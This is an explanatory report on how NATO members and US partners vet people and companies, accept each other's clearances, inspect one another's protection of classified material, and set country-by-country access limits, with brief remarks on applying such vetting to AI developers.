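The German and American officials can use the same form because governments worked out a common version. In 1986 the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, or MISWG, began to write shared procedures for weapons programmes that countries ran jointly outside NATO. In 2023 DVIDS, the US military's media service, described MISWG as an informal body. MISWG's templates therefore bind a state only once the state has put them into an agreement, a contract or its own rules.

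The group's early work dealt with everyday paperwork. MISWG (1989) provided a model set of security instructions for joint programmes, for use where national policies differed. MISWG's *Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet* (1991) had separate sections for the request and the reply, and recommended sending them by fax. MISWG (2007) divided international visit requests into one-time, recurring and emergency requests, and amendments to earlier ones.

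These formats spread well beyond the programmes the group designed them for. NATO's directive uses the same four types of visit request. The Council of the European Union's guidelines include a sample information sheet and allow other designs if the content is the same.

The group has since taken on less routine subjects. SEPOS's *Multinational Industrial Security Working Group* (2023), a Swiss government page, lists working groups on visits and clearance assurances, transport, FOCI, and rules and procedures. Less formal groups discuss cyber security, supply chains and sensitive but unclassified information. Common practices on FOCI could help governments understand each other's decisions about owners, but each government would still make its own.

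Countries also use different classification levels. Britain has no CONFIDENTIAL level, so it generally protects a partner's CONFIDENTIAL documents as if they were SECRET. The UK government warns its officials not to take this too far, for example by requiring a partner's staff to hold SECRET clearances to see their own country's CONFIDENTIAL material.

Countries disagree most clearly about RESTRICTED, the lowest classification level. NATO requires no facility clearance for it, but members may require one of companies on their own territory. In 2015, nine of the 28 members did, including Canada, Denmark, Turkey and, for military contracts only, the Netherlands. Four of the nine also required personnel clearances. Britain and Germany required neither.

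Suppose the Danish navy wants a British company to service a radar, and the manual is NATO RESTRICTED. A Danish company would need a facility clearance for this work, but the British company cannot get one because Britain does not grant them at that level. NATO does not allow Denmark to impose its extra national requirements on Britain or British companies, so the navy cannot require the clearance.

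The navy relies on the contract instead. NATO's standard clause for RESTRICTED work requires the British company to appoint a security officer, brief everyone who uses the manual, and keep it in a locked cabinet or a room with controlled access. Passwords must have at least nine characters, and users must change them at least every 180 days. The company checks its own computers against these requirements and sends the navy a written statement that they comply.

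The company makes this attestation itself, and no government backs it. But the clause also requires the company to let the navy's representatives inspect its premises, a right that NATO's standard security aspects letter does not give the customer. The navy can therefore do its own inspections for its least sensitive secrets, but it would depend on British inspectors for SECRET work.

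## When does one country accept another's vetting of people?

The German company that makes the missile's cooling unit needs cleared engineers as well as a cleared site. If one of those engineers has to visit the American company to test the unit, American officials accept a clearance assurance from Germany that covers her up to SECRET, instead of vetting her themselves. Reciprocity between allies usually means accepting this kind of assurance.

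The engineer does not receive an American clearance, and American officials still decide what she needs to know for the test. Reciprocity goes further inside the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an agency that takes over responsibility for a cleared contractor employee to rely on the earlier investigation, unless the agency learns of seriously adverse information that nobody has yet considered.

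Australia comes closer to this with its Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It may recognise a clearance from one of these countries and transfer it into an Australian one, according to *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024), guidance from AGSVA, the government's vetting agency. An employer or other sponsor has to request the transfer, and the person first needs a waiver of the rule that only citizens can hold Australian clearances.

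### What NATO requires before a clearance

As with facilities, NATO members have agreed on minimum checks for people, which are set out in NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020). People need a clearance before they can see NATO information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, although national law determines whether ministers, members of parliament and judges need one.

For CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET clearances, the investigation must cover at least the last five years, or the time since the person turned 18 if that is shorter. The person fills in a questionnaire, and officials verify their identity and citizenship, then check security and police records. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the investigation covers ten years, or seven if it includes interviews, and officials must also look into the person's finances, education, jobs and military service. A country can therefore clear someone for SECRET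 without interviewing them or looking at their debts, though many countries do more than the minimum.

The directive lists 14 matters that officials must weigh. Some concern loyalty, such as spying, terrorism or close ties to people involved in them. Others concern conduct, including crime, drug use, heavy drinking, earlier security breaches and lying on the questionnaire. Officials also consider whether someone could pressure the person through blackmail, money troubles or relatives abroad. None of these matters automatically leads to a refusal. Debts or a vulnerable spouse, for example, need not count against someone whose loyalty and reliability are otherwise undisputed. Two countries could therefore both follow the directive and reach different decisions about the same person.

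A clearance lasts at most ten years for CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET, and seven for COSMIC TOP SECRET. Renewal requires a new questionnaire and any further checks under national law. If a contractor's employee is still waiting for renewal when the clearance expires, the authorities may allow access for another 12 months, after which it must stop.

Between these reviews, the employer has to notice if something changes, which NATO calls aftercare. Managers should watch for worrying behaviour, staff should report changes in their personal circumstances, and the employer must pass relevant concerns to the authority that granted the clearance. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) warns that a clearance assesses a person only at the time of vetting, and that officials rely on employers to tell them what happens afterwards. An employer may be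 slow to report an engineer it cannot easily replace.

### How one government confirms a clearance to another

NATO allows three ways to confirm a personnel clearance. The usual confirmation states who the person is, which government cleared them, to what level and until when. A government can instead confirm the clearance in a visit request. In urgent cases, a national authority may contact a NATO body's security office directly by other means. The person may carry the confirmation only in exceptional circumstances.

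Like the sheet for facilities, the form has a space for remarks but no field for what the investigators found. If the government later suspends, withdraws or changes the clearance, it must tell everyone it gave the confirmation to.

Some national checks do not count abroad. Britain has several kinds of vetting, but only two give access to other countries' secrets. The Security Check covers information up to SECRET and takes a month on average, while Developed Vetting covers TOP SECRET and takes three to six months. A British employee who has passed only a Counter-Terrorist Check holds a valid clearance at home but cannot work on a NATO CONFIDENTIAL contract.

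### Who decides in the hard cases?

These rules are simplest for a German who has always lived in Germany and works for a German company. If the company hires a Spanish engineer for a contract that involves NATO SECRET information, NATO's industrial directive normally requires Germany to obtain a clearance or assurance from Spain, so Spain decides whether the engineer is cleared.

Vetting by Spain works badly for a Spanish citizen who left at 20 and has lived in Munich for 15 years, because Spanish records will contain little about her adult life. As a fallback, Germany may clear her itself if German law allows. She must have lived in Germany for at least five consecutive years, German records must contain nothing adverse, and Germany must ask Spain to confirm that it knows of no reason to refuse her. Germany cannot use this route for COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance. Britain applies the same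 five-year rule to foreign employees of British contractors on NATO contracts.

If the engineer also holds Argentine citizenship, the authority that vets her must consider whether her loyalties might conflict. If it is satisfied that they do not, her second citizenship is not in itself a reason to refuse. When Germany grants the clearance, it should also seek assurances from her other countries "where appropriate", so it can use its judgment about when to ask. If her second citizenship were Iranian, for example, asking would reveal to the Iranian government that one of its citizens was about to work on NATO secrets.

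A citizen of a state outside NATO, such as India, has no NATO government to vouch for them, so a member such as Germany decides whether the person is suitable for access to information up to NATO SECRET. If the person serves in Germany's armed forces or ministries, the NATO personnel directive requires Germany to be willing to share similar secrets of its own with India, to vet the person as rigorously as a NATO citizen, and to have the legal power to punish a leak. Germany could not give the person NATO's nuclear information. Permanent residents of Canada are an exception, because the directive treats them as NATO nationals. American contractors also need the consent of the NATO Office of Security and the body that awarded the contract.

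Time abroad can be harder to deal with than citizenship. Suppose a German applicant spent three of the last five years in Vietnam. Germany must cover that period by other means, which may include asking the Vietnamese authorities. If they do not reply, or Germany does not trust the reply, it could interview former colleagues. Germany makes the decision, and the directive does not limit how many years may remain unverified. The British guidance warns only that people who have lived in the UK for too short a time may wait longer.

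The host country may also learn something damaging about a person after another ally has cleared them. If Spain cleared the Spanish engineer and the German police then discover that she has large gambling debts, Germany must inform Spain immediately. Spain decides whether she keeps her clearance. If Spain withdraws it, the company must bar her from classified work at CONFIDENTIAL or above. If Spain lets her keep it, Germany can probably still deny her access to the secrets, because members authorise access within their own areas of responsibility. But the duty to notify other countries applies when a clearance is suspended or withdrawn, so if Spain does neither, an Italian authority that had accepted its earlier confirmation might never hear about the debts.

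### Limited access for non-citizens in the United States

The United States does not give security clearances to non-citizens. It can give them a limited access authorisation, which lets them see particular secrets for a particular contract. The Code of Federal Regulations reserves this for rare cases in which a non-citizen has unusual skills that the contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available.

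An American sonar company that wants to employ an Indian specialist in underwater acoustics must first obtain an export licence or a US disclosure official's decision that the specialist may have the information. A senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the application. According to DCSA, the specialist then goes through the type of investigation used for Top Secret clearances, even though the authorisation allows access only up to Secret.

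The authorisation excludes nuclear weapons information, intelligence, codes and the equipment that protects communications, and anything the United States has not found releasable to India. This last exclusion resembles NATO's condition for non-NATO citizens. In both cases, officials assume that a person's government might obtain any secrets they show that person. Access ends when the project ends. If the specialist moves to another contractor, the new employer must justify the need again, as DCSA's *FAQs* explain.

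The company also needs a technology control plan, unless DCSA finds its existing procedures adequate. The plan sets out which information the specialist may see and how the company will prevent access to the rest, for example with distinctive badges, escorts or a separate work area. The specialist's American colleagues receive a copy so they know what they may discuss. Cleared companies need such plans for foreign employees and long-term foreign visitors, including those who never see classified information.

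### When the employer does the screening

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US rules on exporting weapons and related technical data, and they continue to apply after an export. A Canadian company that lawfully receives American drawings of an unclassified missile part may still need US permission to show them to an employee who is also a citizen of another country.

Companies long complained that this forced them to treat staff differently by nationality, which could break their own countries' human rights laws. The State Department responded with section 126.18, introduced in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) and now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. Employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand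 or Switzerland generally need no individual US approval. A company whose domestic law prevents it from using that nationality rule has two other options.

The company can rely on a security clearance from the government of the country where it operates. DDTC, the State Department office that administers ITAR, accepted a clearance at any level in its guidance on the 2011 rule, *Frequently Asked Questions*. Otherwise, the company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, such as China, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or business there, a salary from it, and continuing contact with its agents or citizens.

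A Canadian engineer born in Shanghai would not fail the vetting merely for visiting her parents. The State Department said that family ties and travel did not automatically disqualify someone if they posed no risk that the drawings would be diverted. If a Chinese university also paid her, the company would have to presume a risk and keep the drawings from her unless the State Department decided otherwise.

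The company makes the first judgement about what counts as substantive, and DDTC asked companies to consult it only as a last resort. The American exporter does not have to check that the screening took place, but the company must keep its records for five years and show them to US officials on request.

Section 126.18 covers classified items in only one case. Citizens of Australia or the United Kingdom who also hold another nationality may receive them without a further licence if they work for an approved organisation and have a clearance equivalent to US SECRET or above. The clearance may come from Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so an ally's clearance can replace an American licensing decision.

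For AI developers, the contacts test may be more useful than NATO's rules, because governments rarely vet people who don't do classified work. The need for such a test became clear on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could access two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and also blocked its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

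Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that developers, many of whose researchers come from abroad, adopt technology control plans with screening based on section 126.18. Most employees would need only basic checks, while those who could copy model weights would face the most thorough vetting. Developers would also have to log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate restricted information that was never in a file. California law requires employers that hire an outside investigator to describe the inquiry to candidates and let them request the report, which could reveal what counterintelligence officers know. If the government did the vetting, it could keep the file and give the company only a recommendation.

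### Does vetting work, and is it equally good everywhere?

It is hard to measure how much betrayal vetting prevents. Officials cannot tell how many of the people they refused would have leaked secrets, because those people never received any. A government also would not give secrets to randomly chosen, unvetted employees as a test. Vetting may deter some would-be spies from applying, and they would not appear in the records. Some cleared insiders have leaked secrets, so vetting does not stop everyone.

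The State Department offered one piece of evidence for its contacts test. An opponent of the 2011 rule had pointed to Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three naturalised US citizens prosecuted by the government. The department replied that its rule would not have applied to them, but that all three would have failed the test if it had. This evidence is weak because investigators can find suspicious contacts much more easily once they know whom to look at, and because the cases of three known offenders don't show how many loyal employees would also fail.

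Because betrayal is rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag far more loyal employees than spies. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 employees would eventually pass on secrets, and that a test flags 9 of them but also 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 5,000 loyal people, or more than 500 for every spy it caught. An employer could not sensibly dismiss them all, so someone would have to investigate further and use judgement. Vetting is probably better at removing people with obvious problems than at identifying a future traitor with a clean record.

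NATO members share a minimum vetting standard, but their national standards differ above it. American contractors' employees undergo continuous checks or periodic reinvestigation, and some US agencies can require a polygraph. NATO requires neither a polygraph nor continuous checks, and it requires a search of central criminal records only where a country has them. Partners outside the alliance, such as Japan under its new clearance law, write their own rules. Countries could compare how many applicants they refuse and how many clearances they later withdraw, but the confirmation form includes neither figure. A high refusal rate might also mean either stricter vetting or worse applicants.

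## Who checks that an ally protects classified material as promised?

When Germany assures Norway that a shipyard can guard SECRET drawings, Norway needs reason to trust German vetting and inspection. The yard's security officer checks daily practice, and German officials check the yard. If the drawings belong to a NATO project, the NATO Office of Security, a staff body at the alliance's headquarters, may check the German officials. A state that shares secrets with Germany can also send a team to study the German system, as the United States does with its partners. The security officer sees the most but works for the company. Foreign visitors are more independent, but they come every few years at best and see mostly what their hosts show them.

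### The company and its own government

Suppose an engineer leaves a SECRET drawing on a desk overnight. NATO treats this as an infraction if everyone who could enter the building had a suitable clearance, because nobody unauthorised could have seen the drawing. If an uncleared cleaner could have walked past the desk alone, the incident is a breach, because the drawing may have been compromised. The company's security officer sends the national authority an initial report and later a final one that includes the corrective steps.

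The difference between a breach and an infraction can depend on facts that only the company has, such as the door records for that night. An officer who wanted to avoid trouble could report a breach as an infraction, and the authority would have difficulty finding out. But outside inspectors would probably not learn about the drawing without the officer.

The national authority, or the designated security authority where the two are separate, is responsible for inspecting contractors. It can require a particular company to take extra security measures. If it knows or suspects that a company has lost NATO information, it must investigate and promptly tell the other members concerned and, where applicable, the NATO Office of Security. NATO's provisions on facility clearances give the authority a right to inspect but set no interval, so one country could inspect its contractors every year and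 another every five years, and both would comply.

The rules are firmer for NATO's most sensitive material. At least every 24 months, national authorities must inspect the organisations that hold it, unless NATO has done so itself. These inspections rely heavily on registries, the offices that record where each document is, who has received it and when it was destroyed.

DCSA's *NATO Sub-Registry* describes how these checks work in the United States. A sub-registry accounts for NATO documents and oversees the "control points" that hold them. Its staff review each control point on site every 24 months. Between visits, control point staff log the documents, record who has had access, make spot checks, report a full inventory once a year and prepare a certificate whenever they destroy a document. A reviewer can therefore check the log against the certificates and the documents in the safe.

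### What the NATO Office of Security can inspect

The NATO Office of Security oversees how the alliance's rules work in practice and advises those who apply them. It has the most authority over NATO's own bodies. The industrial directive requires it to supervise and periodically inspect the offices that manage NATO's joint programmes. It can also make periodic examinations in member states, but only if the national or designated security authority agrees. It needs the same agreement to advise companies that work on NATO programmes.

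Suppose a German company builds a radar for a NATO programme. The Office can inspect the programme's managers without the German government's agreement. It needs German officials' agreement to examine how they oversee the company, and would need it again to inspect the company's premises, because the directive's list of the Office's duties includes no right to enter a contractor's premises on its own authority. There appears to be no public count of NATO inspectors' visits to contractors.

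Public accounts of the Office's inspections are rare. *Inspection visit by the NATO Office of Security (NOS)*, a notice from the Directorate for Security of Classified Information in what is now North Macedonia, describes one in Skopje in May 2012. A NATO team spent four days in the country assessing its progress in preparing to join NATO. As part of that visit, a representative of the Office inspected the Directorate and the registries at ministries and other state bodies. The notice mentions no company.

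The inspector looked at how protection of NATO information had developed since the previous inspection and gave a positive initial assessment. The results were to go into NATO's report on the country's preparations for membership. The account comes from the inspected agency and predates the final findings, so it is better evidence of what an inspector looks at than of how well the country did.

A bad result could have slowed North Macedonia's application, but the Office has less leverage over existing members. The directive's list of duties does not specify who receives a report on a member state, and it attaches no penalty to a bad one. A member can take a problem to NATO's Security Committee, which writes the security rules and makes recommendations to the North Atlantic Council. But the Council decides by consensus, so the country at fault could block a formal rebuke. Other members could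 still respond on their own by sharing less with it.

### Stricter terms for countries outside NATO

NATO has a stronger position with non-members than with members because it must certify a non-member's security arrangements before releasing classified information to it. NATO must then survey those arrangements at least every two years. A new member also has to meet NATO's standards, but once it has joined, its partners have no simple way to make it prove again that it meets them.

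NATO has to visit partners outside the alliance at least every two years, while the industrial directive requires only "periodic" examinations of members. A government that doubted another member's security therefore could not cite a two-year deadline for a NATO visit. Non-members do not necessarily protect secrets better, since members also have national inspections, shared rules and more contact with each other's officials.

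NATO has another route when it has no certified agreement with a country. Suppose a Dutch company working on a NATO contract wants to hire a subcontractor in a country outside the alliance, and only Germany has a security agreement with that country. The country can give an interim undertaking, which NATO calls a Security Assurance, to protect NATO's information at least as strictly as its agreement with Germany requires. Before the company places the subcontract, the Dutch authority must receive the undertaking and a copy of the German agreement and consent in writing.

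The Netherlands would then depend on whatever Germany had learned about the third country's security. Dutch officials could learn from the agreement what that country had promised Germany, but little about whether it kept its promises.

### How the United States surveys its partners

A signed security agreement is evidence that a government intends to protect American secrets to the American standard. To find out whether it can, American officials conduct security surveys, which are visits to study that government's security system.

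The National Disclosure Policy Committee organises these checks. Its members come from the Pentagon, the armed services, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and it sets policy on which military secrets the United States may share with whom. In 2016, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), a Pentagon agency, provided the committee's secretariat, and DTSA's director chaired the committee. According to DTSA's *Secretariats for the National Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC)*, the secretariat led both the evaluation of foreign security programmes and the negotiation of security agreements. The same office therefore negotiated agreements and judged whether partners could keep them. This helps its officials ask informed questions, but may also make them reluctant to find that an agreement they worked on has failed.

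On a survey, the team meets the officials responsible for security and asks how they protect classified information. It also asks the US embassy for its views. The team studies laws and regulations, how the country vets people and guards buildings, and how American documents travel from the national authority down to the people who use them. It covers industry as well as government, and looks for changes since the last visit. Foreign security officials make similar reviews of the American system.

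Officials in a country that builds parts for American missiles might tell a visiting team that only cleared staff can collect drawings from the central registry. The team could ask to see the rule, the list of cleared staff and the record of a recent collection. It would learn whether the procedure exists and whether the officials understand it. It would learn much less about a factory it did not visit, or about what an engineer does with a drawing after collecting it.

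A survey depends heavily on what the host government chooses to say, so the committee can also ask the intelligence agencies for their own counterintelligence assessment. The agencies could warn, for instance, that a hostile service had recruited people in the ministry that hosted the visit.

### What auditors found in 2003

The best public evidence on these surveys is an old report, *Defense Trade* (2003), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. It examined how officials decided whether to release advanced weapons. The auditors looked at countries for which the committee had approved an exception involving such weapons or technologies between 1997 and 2002. An exception is a release that the standing policy would otherwise forbid, usually because the secret is classified above the level set for that country. About 70% of the countries covered by the policy had received at least one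 exception.

The committee aimed to survey each country every five years, and the auditors counted a survey as outdated if it was at least five years old. They applied the same five-year limit to the Central Intelligence Agency's risk assessments, although the committee wanted new ones every two years.

| State of the document | Security surveys | CIA risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| current | 70% | 22% |
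| outdated | 23% | 66% |
| never completed | 7% | 12% |

The surveys look much better than the CIA assessments, which relied less on the host's cooperation. But GAO calculated that more than half of the current surveys would be out of date by the end of 2003. Unless the committee carried out new ones, at most about a third of these countries would then have a current survey.

Staffing was part of the explanation. One person scheduled the surveys alongside other duties, and the secretariat carried them out as a side task with the help of volunteers from the committee. Some governments did not cooperate, and unrest prevented visits to other countries. The secretariat said the CIA could not meet some requests for updated assessments because it had fewer resources and other priorities. American rules also allowed officials to use embassies' security assessments, but committee officials said they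 had not done so because embassies often did not prepare them.

The committee's secretariat said that the committee sometimes granted exceptions allowing a release without a survey because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Members normally had ten days to vote on a request, which would leave no time to organise a survey if one was missing. The committee denied two of the 330 exceptions it reviewed over about four years.

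That low number does not prove that the committee approved requests carelessly. Officials said they approved most exceptions with conditions, and agencies withdrew five requests involving weapons or technology before a decision. Agencies may also have avoided making requests they expected to lose. Still, with so few refusals, a country's poor security seems to have changed the terms of a release more often than it prevented one.

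The committee also missed useful information. A group led by the State Department collected intelligence on countries that had illegally passed American weapons to others, but did not share it with the committee. In one recent case, an intelligence agency found that a country asking for an advanced weapon could not protect American secrets, but did not tell the committee during its review. Committee officials said such cases were not typical.

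The Pentagon rejected some of this criticism, saying that the report appeared to mislead readers about how much information members had and that a schedule for surveys already existed. It agreed to set priorities for updating the CIA assessments, but not to draw up the survey plan that GAO had recommended. GAO replied that the existing schedule depended on volunteers, and that a plan should explain why each survey was needed and what staff it would require. Committee officials had a reasonable point about cost, since a country that asks for one exception in 20 years may not justify a visit every five years.

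The figures describe the system in 2003, not how current the surveys are today. The Pentagon had just introduced a better database, whose effect GAO could not yet judge, and was starting a programme to monitor how foreign governments used sensitive American equipment. Surveys were still an official task in 2016, according to DTSA's description, which gives no numbers for staff, visits or overdue countries.

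### Safeguards that need no inspection

American officials also limit how much the United States would lose if a buyer let a weapon's secrets out, rather than relying only on the buyer's locks and clearances. They can sell a version with less advanced technology, withhold the software's source code, or build in features that make the weapon hard to take apart and copy. They can also delay delivery until American forces have something better.

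GAO noted that a delay protects the American lead only if the newer American weapon arrives on time. The US Air Force first expected to field its F/A-22 fighter in September 1995, but by 2003 the estimate was December 2005. A foreign buyer with a fixed delivery date could have received its aircraft long before the American replacement was ready.

### What an inspection can establish

An inspection is good at finding widespread neglect but can easily miss a single theft. Inspectors can read the law, count the staff, check that people with access have clearances and see whether a registry can find its documents. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 documents and an inspector asks to see 20 at random. If 50 are missing, the inspector has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is missing, the chance is 2%.

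Even a full inventory would miss many thefts, because a spy who copies a document, or an intruder who copies files from a network, leaves the originals in place. Inspectors can check whether the company records activity on its network and whether anyone reads the records. Records that show nothing unusual do not prove that the network is clean, because an intruder may have avoided being recorded or erased the evidence. Technical specialists could search the machines for traces of an intrusion, but that is a different and much longer job than interviewing officials and checking a registry.

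An inventory of an AI developer's model weights would have this weakness. It could confirm where the authorised copies were, but it could not rule out that a thief had another.

Because visits to allies need the host's agreement, the host usually has time to prepare. Staff can complete overdue inventories and renew expired clearances before the inspectors arrive. This makes the country's security look better than it normally is, though the preparation may improve it for a while. Problems that inspectors find despite this preparation are therefore stronger evidence than a clean result.

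Outsiders can rarely see the results. GAO published percentages for groups of countries but didn't name those that had failed to cooperate or had never had a survey. Such details would help spies, but keeping them secret also protects officials from embarrassment.

The committee was franker with the US National Security Council. Its annual report to the council listed releases of military secrets to foreign recipients that officials knew could not protect them as well as the United States did. A country's access to American secrets therefore does not prove that it passed a survey.

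## Why do some allies get more access than others?

States limit what each partner country can receive by subject and level of secrecy. An American company can usually share more with a British supplier than with a German one, and more with a German supplier than with an Indian one, even if all three protect technical drawings equally well. The American system is the best documented, although the limits for individual countries are secret.

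### How the United States sets a country's limits

No foreign government is entitled to American military secrets, as Batten wrote in *United States National Disclosure Policy* (2001), a Pentagon fact sheet for an Australian defence conference. Officials may release them only if they identify a clear benefit to the United States and expect the recipient to protect them to the American standard.

Suppose Poland wants to buy an American air-defence radar whose manuals are SECRET. Under an older Pentagon handbook, available from the Federation of American Scientists, a stronger defence for an important ally would count as a benefit of releasing them. Profit for the radar's maker would not be enough on its own, and neither, normally, would good relations with Poland, because they rarely depend on one sale. Officials must also weigh the damage if the secrets leaked, and release only what the purpose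 requires. Poland would therefore learn how to operate and repair the radar, but not how to build one.

Officials also check Poland's ceiling, the highest level the policy's classified annex allows for that country and subject. The annex covers eight categories of military information. The table shows two of the unnamed countries from a sample chart in Batten's fact sheet.

| Category of information | Country A | Country B |
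|---|---|---|
| organisation and training of forces | SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |
| equipment in production or service | SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |
| research and development | CONFIDENTIAL | none |
| how to manufacture equipment | CONFIDENTIAL | none |
| joint operations, US forces in the region, North American defence | none | none |
| intelligence about foreign forces | TOP SECRET | SECRET |

Country A can receive TOP SECRET intelligence but nothing above CONFIDENTIAL on how to manufacture a weapon. A likely reason is that intelligence about a common enemy helps an ally fight and soon goes out of date, while manufacturing secrets would let the ally build the weapon itself for decades. (Policymakers have proposed country tiers for AI chips and model weights too.)

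A ceiling does not authorise any particular release. If Poland's ceiling for equipment were CONFIDENTIAL, officials could not give Poland even unclassified details of the radar, or a price, until an authorised official had approved release of the SECRET manuals. According to DSCU, this avoids giving the false impression that the United States intends to provide the secrets.

Most requests are routine. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) reported that about 7,000 arms sales cases go through review each year. One official estimated that more than 70% of cases continue existing sales, such as updates or support for equipment the country already has. The responsible disclosure officer can approve these if existing policy or precedent covers them. Past access therefore makes further access easier, and a country that has flown American fighters for 30 years has an advantage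 over a new customer with equally good security.

Requests without a precedent may need several specialist reviews. If Poland wanted an aircraft with stealth, night vision and satellite navigation, a different group might review each technology, and any of them could block the sale. To get such a request approved, officials often try changing the equipment, for instance by substituting a less sensitive radio.

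The National Disclosure Policy Committee can also grant an exception to the ceilings, even for a country that is not an ally. According to Aftergood's *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (2017), the US Missile Defense Agency sought three exceptions between 2007 and 2011 so that Russian officials could attend missile defence tests. The committee allowed them to hear and see classified information only under controlled conditions. Russian officials attended two of the tests, and the agency never invited them to the third.

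War can also change the limits quickly. Under the older handbook, an American commander facing actual or imminent hostilities could disclose information up to TOP SECRET to an allied force taking part in the fighting, and notify Washington immediately afterwards.

### The Five Eyes

The disclosure policy does not cover nuclear information, encryption equipment or signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Other officials control these under separate rules, so a country can have generous access to American missiles but little to American signals intelligence.

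The United States' closest partners in signals intelligence are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Together, the five countries form the Five Eyes, which grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. Members generally do not spy on each other, but this restraint does not extend to the United States' other intelligence partners.

*Comprehensive and Focused Cooperation*, a classified American list made public by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, puts the other four members in "Tier A", for comprehensive cooperation. "Tier B", for focused cooperation, has 20 countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The list is more than ten years old and seems to concern operations on computer networks, so it may not describe other kinds of intelligence or today's arrangements.

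Intelligence tiers need not follow alliances. Neutral Austria and Switzerland are in Tier B, while France, a NATO member, is in neither Tier A nor Tier B. New Zealand is in Tier A even though the United States suspended its treaty obligation to defend the country in 1986, after New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

### AUKUS and the licence exemption

Australia and Britain have also gained easier access to American weapons technology through AUKUS, their 2021 pact with the United States. The Star's *Australia, Britain, US drop defence trade barriers to propel AUKUS* (2024) reported that Australia would buy three to five American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. Australia and Britain would then build a new class that includes American technology.

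AUKUS requires companies in Australia, Britain and the United States to exchange large amounts of technical data, and American arms export rules normally require licences or other approvals for this. Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 had already exempted some transfers within approved groups of British and Australian users, but they might not have covered all the planned work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*. Congress therefore ordered a broader exemption, which took effect in September 2024.

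Suppose a British company wants to send American drawings of a submarine pump to an Australian supplier. It needs no American licence if both companies are authorised users, the transfer takes place within the three countries and the technology is not on a list of exclusions. British and Australian companies become authorised users after they sign a set of terms and the governments vet them. American companies qualify if they are registered with the State Department and eligible for export licences.

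The exemption can cover classified drawings, but it removes only the licence requirement. The companies still need any clearances that the classification requires. The Australian supplier also needs American authorisation to pass the drawings, or any pumps it makes from them, to a French company.

The list of exclusions is the main limit. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that about 18% were ineligible for the exemption because of the list. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, so an exclusion usually meant a short delay rather than a refusal. The 18% is hard to interpret because it counts all requests equally, even though one excluded drawing could hold up a whole submarine. It may also overstate the share of trade affected, since companies that could already use the exemption had less reason to apply for a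 licence.

Some of the exclusions concern submarines, the central purpose of AUKUS. One commenter on the rule objected that restrictions on submarine technical data would disrupt the work, but the State Department kept them to protect critical technologies. The final rule of December 2025 did not extend the exemption to more technologies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025), the researcher Corben complained that the controls still affect whether an Australian technician may even look at a technology.

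More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by the end of 2025. There is less evidence about trade. According to early Australian government figures in Defence Connect's *Industry uplift underway during export licence-free environment with UK, US*, the reforms gave more than 210 Australian companies access and led to over $25 million in licence-free exports in less than six months. That is small compared with the A$5 billion of exports covered by the 900 Australian permits that officials said the reforms would remove. But companies were still enrolling, and the $25 million does not include American exports to Australia, where the new American exemption matters most.

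Canada is in the Five Eyes but not in this arrangement. Companies asked the State Department to include Canada, or at least give it the same terms. The department replied that Congress had written the exemption only for Britain and Australia. Canada has an older exemption from American arms licensing, with different conditions, so it is not necessarily worse off for every product.

### NATO members and partners

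NATO members have the same basic rules for protecting one another's secrets, but membership does not give a government access to all of those secrets. NATO marks nuclear information ATOMAL and protects it under a separate 1964 agreement, and it marks signals intelligence BOHEMIA. A Dutch officer with a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance would need specific authorisation to see either.

NATO has also treated seven non-members as a favoured group: Australia, Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Joining changes a country's legal position as well as its access. For example, the Finnish government submitted a bill to Parliament that proposed accepting the members' security agreement and ending the two arrangements that had covered Finland as a partner.

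Other partners have certified security agreements with NATO, and the terms can become more formal over time. Australia first relied on an exchange of letters from 2005. Its government later proposed replacing the letters with a full agreement that would set uniform standards and procedures, according to a treaty document from the Australian Parliament.

Countries that have given only an interim undertaking are on the lowest tier. The undertaking can let a company work on a particular NATO contract, but it does not give access to other NATO secrets.

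The United States uses a similar method when it sells a missile to a country with which it has no general security agreement. Besides accepting the usual conditions on American arms sales, the country must promise to report losses promptly and admit American security experts for as long as it holds the missile or the information. Close allies make much the same promises, but they make them once for many programmes, while this country would have to negotiate again for its next purchase.

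### Japan changed its laws twice

Japan has been a US treaty ally since the 1950s, but for a long time its secrecy laws were weak and uneven. In 2007 investigators found data on Aegis, an American naval radar and missile system, at the home of a Japanese petty officer. At the time, an ordinary civil servant who leaked a secret faced at most a year in prison, although a separate law allowed up to ten years for leaks about equipment supplied by the United States. The two countries signed a general security agreement later that year.

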